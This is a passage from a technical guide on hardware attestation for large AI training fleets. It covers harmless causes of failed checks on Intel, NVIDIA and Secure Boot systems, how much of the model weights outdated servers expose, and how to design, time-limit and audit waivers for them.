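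An operator could have recognised this mistake by checking the same evidence against list 18. If only the affected processors failed, and Intel's advisory required nothing beyond microcode that the servers already had, an error in the list was a more likely cause than an attack. Even after Intel fixed the error, a server could keep failing until its infrastructure provider obtained new certificates and anyone with a cache refreshed it.

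Intel's verification library also left out some TDX advisories, so engineers got the right label but an incomplete explanation. In Intel's example, the library returned only five of the seven advisories for an out-of-date server. For recovery 18, Intel worked around this by copying the two missing advisories, INTEL-SA-01036 and INTEL-SA-01099, into a part of the list that the library did read. This helped only in some cases on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors.

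| TDX module | Rest of the TCB | Advisories without the workaround | Advisories with the workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | Correct | Correct |
| Outdated | Current | Some missing | Some missing |
| Current | Outdated | Correct | Some repeated |
| Outdated | Outdated | Some missing | Correct |

An engineer who fixed only the five listed flaws would have seen the server fail again and might have suspected tampering. The engineer could have found the full set of advisories by reading Intel's signed list directly.

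Some unfavourable results are permanent. Once a processor passes its end-of-servicing date, Intel stops checking it for new flaws. From the next TCB recovery, Intel returns the notice INTEL-DOC-10001 for that processor, which can no longer get a positive result. For some SGX flaws, Intel can't tell whether the protected program contains the software fix, so the label SWHardeningNeeded can remain after a developer has installed the fix. In both cases, the engineer should look up the notice or advisory before searching for an intruder.

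### A repaired GPU

A legitimate hardware change can look like tampering. Some NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, for example, develop faults in their memory channels. During diagnostics before a return to the manufacturer, a repair mechanism can permanently switch off the faulty channels by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements have changed.

Drivers before r550.127.05 don't recognise the hardware change as valid, so attestation fails with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA lists five affected drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, and recommends upgrading to r550.127.05 or later. It also suggests that customers show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that a known hardware change, not a breach, caused the failure.

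The advisory alone can't confirm that a repair caused a particular GPU's error, because an altered GPU could produce the same error. The engineer should check the driver version, look for a record of the repair, then upgrade the driver and attest the GPU again. If the GPU passes, the repair is the likely explanation. If it still fails, the advisory no longer explains the mismatch, and the engineer should keep the GPU out of the job.

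Without the advisory, an engineer could easily discard a healthy GPU by following NVIDIA's general advice to replace a system with a persistent mismatch. Because the fuses are permanent, a later rollback to an affected driver would probably make every repaired GPU fail again, while unrepaired GPUs in the same servers would pass. The operator should keep a list of repaired GPUs and include a repaired GPU in the rollback test.

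### New Secure Boot certificates

Many machines use Microsoft certificates from 2011 to check start-up software under Secure Boot, and these have been expiring this year. According to Google Cloud, the expiry date is 27 June 2026 for the certificate used to sign Linux's usual first boot program, and 19 October for the one used to sign the Windows boot loader. Machines with the old certificates can still boot, but they can't get new protection for the start-up process until someone installs the 2023 replacements.

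Installing the replacements changes PCR 7, the register that records Secure Boot settings. The machine would then fail an acceptance rule that requires the old value. Disk unlocking can fail too, because some systems release the disk key only while PCR 7 has its original value.

Microsoft (2026) warns of this problem for Linux confidential virtual machines that customers created on Azure before April 2024. These machines go into recovery mode if customers update the certificates by hand without resealing the disk key (tying it to the new register value). Microsoft recommends recreating the machines and says there are very few of them. Google Cloud tells owners of its Shielded VMs, which need not be confidential, to confirm that they have the recovery keys, unseal any secrets tied to PCR 7, update the certificates and then reseal the secrets to the new value.

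Windows machines usually receive the certificates through monthly updates. Microsoft's *Secure Boot update from 2011 to 2023 certificates* (2026) tells administrators to check events 1801 and 1808 in the system log, or a registry value, to see whether the change is complete. On some Hyper-V machines, the update failed with event 1795 and a message that the "media is write protected". Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* attributes this to a bug that Microsoft fixed in March and April 2026. Both the host and the guest need the fix.

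These log entries support a harmless explanation but don't prove it, because an attacker who controlled the guest could write them too. A better test is to update a clean machine with the same configuration and compare its PCR 7 with the signed value from the machine that failed. The registers for the kernel and its command line should stay the same if only the certificates have changed.

Both companies say the certificates must go in before the new boot software, or the machine may not start. Attesting the machine between the two updates makes a failure easier to diagnose. If a machine still won't boot, Google Cloud suggests temporarily disabling Secure Boot. In an attested fleet, the owner should withhold keys while Secure Boot is off and require new evidence once it is back on.

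### How often harmless failures happen

Good measurements of false alarms are scarce. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting ordinary applications, summarises a 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues. In that study, operating system updates caused false alarms and automatically generated policies reduced them, but the summary gives no rate. Google found that rollout bugs cause most of its attestation failures, but that finding doesn't show how often failures occur.

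It is clearer why genuine updates make servers fail the check than how often this happens. Keylime can use IMA, a Linux feature that records a hash of each file its policy covers, such as every program that runs. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a security update changes these hashes, so a monitoring system reports a violation even when the update is genuine.

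Machines with identical software can have different register values because Linux doesn't always load kernel modules in the same order. Ten modules that can load in any order could produce 10! (about 3.6 million) different final values. A verifier can avoid this problem by using the signed register to confirm that the log is complete, then checking each log entry against the approved list.

In the 2,000-server example, a false alarm that cut off one server during a run would stop the whole job. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) tested Keylime by running a script that was missing from the approved list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and after about three seconds the other servers had cut off their encrypted connections to the machine. A harmless but unlisted maintenance script would presumably have had the same effect.

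Even a low rate produces many failed checks in a fleet of that size. The next table assumes that every server attests once a day and that one real attack a year causes a failed check. The rates are invented, since no measured ones are available.

| False alarms per check | False alarms per year | Chance that a given alarm is the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,300 | 1 in 7,301 |
| 0.1% | 730 | 1 in 731 |
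| 0.01% | 73 | 1 in 74 |

At the middle rate, staff would see two false alarms a day. At half an hour each, investigating them would take 365 hours a year, nearly all of it spent on healthy servers. With a job waiting, staff might naturally start approving failures without investigating them. An attacker could exploit this by tampering with a server during a rollout that was already causing alarms.

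### Reducing false alarms

Most fixes involve getting the right reference values to the verifier before the servers change. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns that a policy generated from a machine's current state is so strict that any kernel or system update will make the machine fail. An operator who uses this method should update a test server first, generate the new policy from it, and have the verifier accept both the old and new policies during the rollout.

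For ordinary software, Keylime has a tool that builds the approved list from a local package repository. If the operator generates the list from the packages that the servers are about to install, it will contain the new hashes before the update begins. The tool also lets the operator exclude files from checking, which reduces alarms, but an attacker could then change those files without causing a failure.

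Signed file hashes make it unnecessary to update the list for every release. In the 2021 paper's design, each update includes signatures for the files it changes, and the verifier accepts a new hash if its signature is valid. According to the paper, this eliminates the risk of false alarms from updates. However, anyone who steals the signing key can approve malicious files.

Some services supply new reference measurements automatically. Since June 2025, Intel has maintained the ones its hosted verifier uses for Google Cloud's TDX machines, so customers no longer have to update them by hand.

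If an unfamiliar measurement appears, the operator may be able to reproduce it. *Kettle* (2026), a paper on attested software builds, describes a system image that anyone can rebuild from its published source. The rebuilt image should have the same measurement as the official release, and the operator can confirm this before approving the release. This doesn't work for most vendor firmware, because the operator rarely has the source code.

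None of these methods prevents faults in the verifier. An operator can catch many of those faults by keeping two test servers outside the job, one that should pass and one with an unapproved version. If the good server fails although nothing on it has changed, the engineer should check the verifier and its collateral before changing the rest of the fleet. If the bad server passes, the owner should stop releasing keys until someone finds out why.

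## Deciding whether to admit an outdated or partly verified server

A server may still fail the acceptance rule after an engineer has ruled out an attack. Its firmware may be one release behind, or so new that the vendor hasn't published reference values for it. Someone has to decide whether the server can join the job anyway, often while thousands of GPUs sit idle. A waiver is a recorded, time-limited permission for such a server to join.

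### Ten failures and eight spares

Suppose ten of the example fleet's 2,000 servers (0.5%) fail attestation when the job starts. The operator has eight spares that pass, so the job is two servers short. The operator can wait for repairs, run a smaller job or admit two of the servers that failed.

Ten is only the average number of failures, so buying two more spares wouldn't solve the problem. If servers fail independently, eight spares are enough for about one start in three. The operator would need 15 spares to cover 95% of starts and 18 to cover 99%. None of these reserves would cover a bad rollout, because those failures aren't independent.

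At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, each hour of waiting costs $32,000. Updating and testing a failed server takes about two hours, so the operator would lose 32,000 GPU-hours, or $64,000, waiting for two servers that make up 0.1% of the fleet. A training team will therefore want to admit them as they are.

Running a smaller job often wastes much less GPU time than waiting. Suppose each complete copy of the model takes 16 servers, so the full job has 125 groups, each training its own copy on different data. With 1,998 servers, the operator can form 124 complete groups and keep the other 14 servers as spares. The job loses 128 GPUs, or 0.8% of its capacity. The training team also has to adjust the batch, the amount of data the job processes in each step. If every group handles 16 sequences, the batch falls from 2,000 to 1,984 sequences, which is unlikely to matter.

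### What one weak server exposes

A report that 99.9% of the servers passed gives little information about the risk to the weights, which depends on how the job divides the model.

In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores a small share of every layer. A GPU can't compute a layer from its share alone, so the GPUs in a group exchange shares just before they need each layer and discard the other GPUs' shares after using it. Every GPU has held every layer by the end of one training step, so an attacker who can read one server's memory during that step can copy the entire model.

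Pipeline parallelism gives each server a fixed block of consecutive layers, called a stage. The server passes its results to the server with the next stage and never needs the other layers. With 16 equal stages, one weak server exposes about 6% of the weights. If $k$ weak servers are spread at random over $S$ stages, the expected share of the model they expose is roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}$$

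| Weak servers | Share of the fleet verified | Weights exposed, fully sharded | Weights exposed on average, 16 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% | 100% | 6% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 100% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 100% | 48% |
| 20 | 99% | 100% | 72% |

An attacker who can choose the servers needs only 16, one from each stage, to collect the whole model, and the fleet would still be 99.2% verified. The operator can limit the exposure to 6% of the model by putting every weak server on the same stage, however many there are.

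Part of a model may still be worth stealing. RAND, a research organisation, warns in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that 25% of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities if the model uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each input. RAND doubts that 1% would be useful, but says this view may change because the field is new. These figures don't apply directly to pipeline stages, because a block of consecutive layers can't run as a model by itself. An owner who wants a margin of safety should still avoid having weak servers on four of the 16 stages.

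Three ordinary practices can undo the protection that pipeline stages give:

- If one key decrypts the whole checkpoint, a weak server that holds this key can read every stage. The owner should use a separate key for each stage.
- If servers copy their training state to peers, as ByteDance's do, a weak server may hold another stage's weights as well as its own.
- If the scheduler assigns stages at random after every restart, a weak server gradually sees all of them. At the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, it would take about a week to see all 16. The copies would date from different points in training, but they could still be valuable.

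Stages also do nothing to prevent sabotage, because every server contributes to the updates that shape the model.

A partly verified server can be as exposed as one that failed verification completely. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for RAND's highest security level, that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends on the main processor's protected environment. If the processor has outdated firmware with a serious flaw, the weights may not stay secret even if all eight GPUs are fully patched.

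An attacker who can read the weights still has to get them out of the building. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB at four bits per parameter, the precision that RAND advises owners to assume. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that in under seven minutes. At 400 KB per hour, the limit in one of RAND's examples, it would take more than 140 years. RAND proposes that limit for a server on which researchers run their own code, and training servers have to exchange data with one another much faster. But an operator can limit the traffic that leaves the cluster, and Thiergart and colleagues call for a physical bandwidth limit around the area that holds the weights. Such a limit makes it safer to admit a weak server if the likely attacker is on the network, but it helps less against an employee who can walk out with a storage drive.

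### NVIDIA's certificate hold

Some attestation results fall between a clean pass and a failure. For example, NVIDIA can place a hold on the certificate behind a set of reference values. According to NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy*, this means that the driver or firmware is early-access software. An operator might want such a release to test it before the general launch or to get an urgent fix sooner.

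NVIDIA's default policy rejects certificates that are on hold because it requires a certificate status of "good". One setting in the verification software lets them pass. The results then include a warning in a separate field from the overall result. A key broker that checks only the overall result could release keys to a server with an early-access driver without anyone noticing.

The setting is also a single switch, so an operator who turns it on for one driver may admit other early-access releases too. The acceptance rule should therefore name the version the operator means to allow and check the reason for the revocation, which version 3.0 of NVIDIA's results format includes. If NVIDIA has revoked the certificate outright, the driver or firmware is no longer usable and the operator has to change versions. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix lists the status of the reference values, so an operator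 can check for a hold before installing anything.

A second setting can weaken the check without producing a warning. The verifier normally includes a random number when checking whether a certificate has been revoked. NVIDIA lets operators turn off the random number and use saved responses, which are faster. The speed could appeal to operators when 2,000 servers with 24,000 GPUs and switches attest together, but a saved response could still list a certificate as good after NVIDIA has revoked it. NVIDIA strongly recommends an encrypted connection when using saved responses, but says this only partly reduces the risk.

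### Parts without a reference value

If a reference value is missing, the verifier has nothing to compare the measurement with, but the part may still be sound. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's results reports whether the verifier could fetch the reference files for the driver and the VBIOS separately from whether the measurements matched. An operator can therefore distinguish a missing file from a mismatch, which is more worrying.

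If the lookup fails for versions on the supported list, NVIDIA tells users not to use those versions and to report the problem. This is sensible for a server that will receive secret weights. Switch trays, however, can pass with unchecked parts, so the operator should list the parts that must have a match and treat a missing result for any of them as a failure.

### Grades instead of a pass or fail

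*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, offers a more general way to describe these cases. It defines eight aspects of a machine that a verifier can grade, including its hardware, its configuration and the programs it has loaded. Each grade is a whole number from −128 to 127. The standard values are 2 to 31 for a good result, 32 to 95 for a warning and 96 to 127 for a machine that the verifier considers untrustworthy. The values −1, 0 and 1 mean that the verifier has reached no conclusion, and a verifier's developer can define grades using the other negative numbers.

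An outdated server fits one of these grades well, a hardware value of 32, which means that all the hardware and firmware is genuine and supported but has known security flaws. The draft's suggested rule admits a machine if every mandatory aspect has a good grade and no disqualifying aspect is untrustworthy. The model owner decides whether an outdated server is admitted by choosing which aspects are mandatory and which are disqualifying.

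| Server's hardware | Value | Admitted if hardware is mandatory? | Admitted if hardware is only on the disqualifying list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, no known flaws | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine, with known flaws | 32 | No | Yes |
| Includes a part that the verifier can't evaluate | 1 | No | Yes |
| Too little evidence for a conclusion | 0 | No | Yes |
| Unrecognised, although the verifier should know it | 97 | No | No |

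An owner who wants to tolerate outdated firmware would be safer keeping hardware mandatory and adding an exception for the value 32 than moving hardware to the disqualifying list. As the table shows, moving it would also admit servers that provided too little evidence.

A single value for hardware also hides differences between servers. The verifier reports the worst grade that applies, so a server with one outdated network card and a server with dangerously old microcode can both receive 32. Voit and colleagues recommend that any supporting evidence in the result refer to the grade it explains. A training fleet's admission rule would need that detail because the two servers may require different decisions.

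Another of the eight grades covers the data that a machine receives from other systems, and it drops to a warning if any of that data comes from a machine with a warning. In a training job, every server uses updates that the others helped compute. If the owner applied this grade strictly to training, which the draft doesn't discuss, admitting one outdated server would put a warning on all 2,000.

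The grades may still change. The May 2026 draft was due to expire on 19 November unless a newer version replaced it.

### Refuse, restrict, shrink or grant a waiver

The best choice for the two missing places depends on how long each option lasts. While the job runs, the operator can repair the other eight failed servers in about two hours and swap two of them in at the next failure. At the Llama 3 run's failure rate, the next failure would come an average of 3.1 hours later. The next table uses the earlier invented figures: weights worth 200 days of the fleet's time and a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft each day.

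| Response | GPU-hours lost | Expected loss from theft, in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the servers and wait two hours | 32,000 | None |
| Run 124 groups for 5.1 hours | About 650 | None |
| Admit two outdated servers for 5.1 hours | None | About 1,600 |
| Admit two outdated servers for 30 days | None | About 230,000 |

Shrinking the job has the lowest total loss. A short waiver comes second, far better than making the whole fleet wait. But the waiver's expected loss grows by 7,680 GPU-hours a day, so after about four days it exceeds the loss from a two-hour wait. The ranking depends on the invented attack rate. If the rate were ten times lower, the short waiver would have a lower loss than shrinking.

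Some jobs can't run on fewer servers, because the training program accepts only a fixed number or a single copy of the model needs all of them. Operators would benefit from testing a smaller configuration before the run, since a team that discovers this problem at start-up can only wait or rely on a waiver.

Refused servers can still do other work. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, systems that need direct access to protected weights run in isolated weight enclaves that allow only signed code, while AI models' research experiments run outside the enclaves. An operator could move outdated servers to this outer area, although their draft doesn't propose this for servers that fail attestation. Ten such servers have 80 GPUs, enough to test hardware or train small models on public data. Machines in the outer area would still need protection, because the draft cuts it off from outside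 networks and treats research code as a critical asset.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA's software doesn't automatically mark a GPU as ready for work after attestation. The user or the control software sets that state, so the operator can mark a restricted server's GPUs as ready while the key broker withholds the keys to the weights.

The case for waivers is strongest when refusing a server would do more harm than its flaw. Intel accepts that owners may need to admit out-of-date machines "within well-defined limits" to keep a service running. A new patch can also be faulty, and some flaws can't be exploited in a particular job. For example, the worst TDX flaw of February 2026 can't be exploited if the guest VMs can't migrate.

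One argument for refusing an outdated or partly verified server is that an attacker who has a choice will look for the weakest server, so strong security on the average server doesn't protect the fleet. Another is that a waiver is easy to renew once it has solved a problem, particularly if the job has come to depend on the server. Azure's default baseline for SGX was almost five years old in September 2025, which shows how long outdated firmware can remain acceptable.

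On balance, an operator should run the job on fewer servers where possible and keep waivers for short gaps. A waiver should never cover a flaw in the component that signs the evidence, because an attacker may have forged the versions in the report, so the owner can't know what the waiver would admit. The same applies to an invalid signature, a revoked certificate or a mismatch that nobody can explain.

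### What happened when others tolerated delay

Operators often run outdated firmware because no update exists for their model of machine. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and searched them for fixes to six SGX flaws. Half of HP's fixes had appeared within 25 days of disclosure, while Lenovo took 125 days to reach the same point. The median across the six manufacturers was 52 days. Some products had the fix before disclosure, while others took many months.

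These delays were measured for flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2020, and the survey covered the manufacturers' products in general, not AI servers. Van Schaik and colleagues also counted only fixes that the manufacturers eventually released, so the true delays may be longer. Large customers may get fixes earlier than the public. Even so, a 30-day waiver could easily expire before the manufacturer has released a fix.

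Microcode in general took longer to reach a BIOS update than these urgent fixes did, with a median of 61 days for Intel and 98 for AMD. Microsoft included three of the six SGX fixes in Windows within a week. But those updates loaded too late in start-up to change the machine's attestation status, so a verifier would still have rejected a machine that had the fix.

Secret Network is a more direct example of tolerance and its limits. It is a blockchain that keeps its users' data private by running on SGX machines that all share one secret seed. In late 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to certain Intel servers could forge attestation. They used this attack on Secret Network's test system to create a fake machine that could read confidential data.

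In response, Secret Network stopped accepting new machines, limited the network to a list of machines it already knew and trusted, and replaced the seed in case someone else had already extracted it. It said it had no evidence that anyone had, and that the researchers had taken nothing from the live network. The list let existing machines stay without new hardware, but this relied on trust in their operators. A company that trains on its own servers could reasonably do the same for a few weeks, but a model owner who uses attestation because it doesn't trust the data centre could not.

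Secret Network's *Upcoming Network Upgrades* then set out a two-step plan for machines whose processors had reached the end of their servicing life. An upgrade in early November would detect these machines and notify their operators, and another in early December would block them. Between the two upgrades, operators could replace the machines and apply to have the new ones added to the list, either through the development team or through a vote of the network's members. A waiver should likewise have a firm end date and give operators a way to keep taking part.

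Other networks have set their deadlines around Intel's. Oasis' *Important SGX update* told operators to get a BIOS update from their hosting provider or manufacturer for a 2023 TCB recovery. It also gave them a tool to check whether each machine would still work after 19 September. A similar check would let the operator of a training fleet count the servers that will fail a future rule while there is still time to fix them.

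### What a sound waiver contains

None of these sources gives a standard form for a waiver in an attested training fleet. The following example is hypothetical, but it contains the details that someone would need to enforce it automatically:

```
Servers:       the two with chip IDs 0417 and 1382
Failed check:  TDX module SVN is 5, and the minimum is 6
Reason:        the flaw requires guest migration, which is off
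Scope:         this job only, pipeline stage 8, key for stage 8
Expires:       12 March at 18:00
Approved by:   two security staff outside the training team
At expiry:     shut down the guests and replace the servers
```

The waiver should name individual chips, because a waiver for "servers with the old module" would also cover any server that an attacker downgraded. It should also list the failed check and the exact version. If a covered server later fails a second check, the waiver no longer applies to it. The middle stages are the best place for such a server because, in a typical language model, the first stage receives the training text and the last stage needs it to measure the model's error.

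The verifier can apply the waiver as an exception to the normal rule:

```
accept if the server passes every check
accept if a signed waiver names this chip
    and the waiver lists every check that failed
    and the versions match those in the waiver
    and the waiver has not expired
```

The approver should be outside the training team, since that team loses most from a delay. RAND's third security level is a useful model because it requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code and allows nobody to bypass this step. RAND also warns about emergency "break glass" access, which can open very sensitive systems while avoiding many of their defences. A waiver is a form of emergency access, so a training manager shouldn't be able to grant one alone. If the owner rents the servers, the owner's staff should sign the waiver, not the data centre's.

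When a waiver expires, the job's scheduler has to shut down the guest and replace the server, because the server otherwise keeps the keys it already has. If no spare is available, the job should restart with fewer groups. Without that option, the waiver will be renewed under the same pressure that led to it.

The owner should also limit how many waivers can be active at once. Two waivers for servers on the same stage add little exposure, but 16 for servers on different stages could expose the whole model.

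RAND's benchmarks give some guidance on how long a waiver should last. At the first level, an organisation has two weeks to update its devices, or a month for systems that are hard to take down. At the second level, production systems have 21 days to install security updates, and at the third they have seven days to install critical ones. The two stricter policies cover firmware and microcode, and under both, a system that misses its deadline loses access. RAND gives the numbers as examples and doesn't present the levels as a formal standard.

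These deadlines would be hard to meet with the BIOS delays that van Schaik and colleagues measured. At a manufacturer with a median delay of 52 days, fewer than half of the fixes would be available after 21 days. An owner who follows RAND's third level would have to remove the affected servers after a week and wait for the manufacturer's fix. An owner who grants waivers instead should keep each one short and require a new decision for each renewal, so that someone reviews the flaw again. Seven days would be a reasonable initial limit, although no published evidence shows that it is the best length.

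### A record that an auditor can test

An auditor must be able to check each exception without relying on the operator's summary. For every key release, the operator should save the evidence, the random number, the collateral, the version of the acceptance rule, the verifier's result and any waiver. RAND's second level requires an append-only log of all sensitive interactions, and key releases belong in such a log.

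The auditor can then repeat the verifier's work. Given the same evidence, collateral and rule, a second verifier should reach the same result, and every key sent to a failing server should have a waiver that was valid at the time. If all 2,000 servers attested again after each of the 466 interruptions in the Llama 3 run, the log would contain about 932,000 results. A computer can recheck all of them, which is better than sampling. If one server in 2,000 received a key improperly, a random sample of 300 servers would miss it 85% of the time.

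Server-hours outside the rule are a useful total, but cases with the same total can differ in the most important respect, which is how long the weights are exposed. Two outdated servers that stay in the job for 30 days account for 1,440 server-hours, or 0.1% of the fleet's total for the month. So do 200 outdated servers that stay for 7.2 hours. In a fully sharded job, the first case exposes the weights for the whole month and the second for only 7.2 hours. The record should therefore also give the number of hours in which at least one outdated server held keys, and the share of the model that those servers could read.

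The auditor should also check the software that decides whether to admit a server. RAND's third security level calls for a protected reference copy of all software that affects the security of the weights, and for frequent comparisons with the copies in use. In an attested fleet, this software should include the verifier, the key broker and the acceptance rule. An operator could loosen the rule for an afternoon and then restore it without leaving a waiver, but the rule version saved for each key release would show the change.

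Finally, the auditor can test the controls directly by having two test servers request keys, one with an expired waiver and then one with a waiver that names a different chip. The key broker should refuse both requests, and both refusals should appear in the log.
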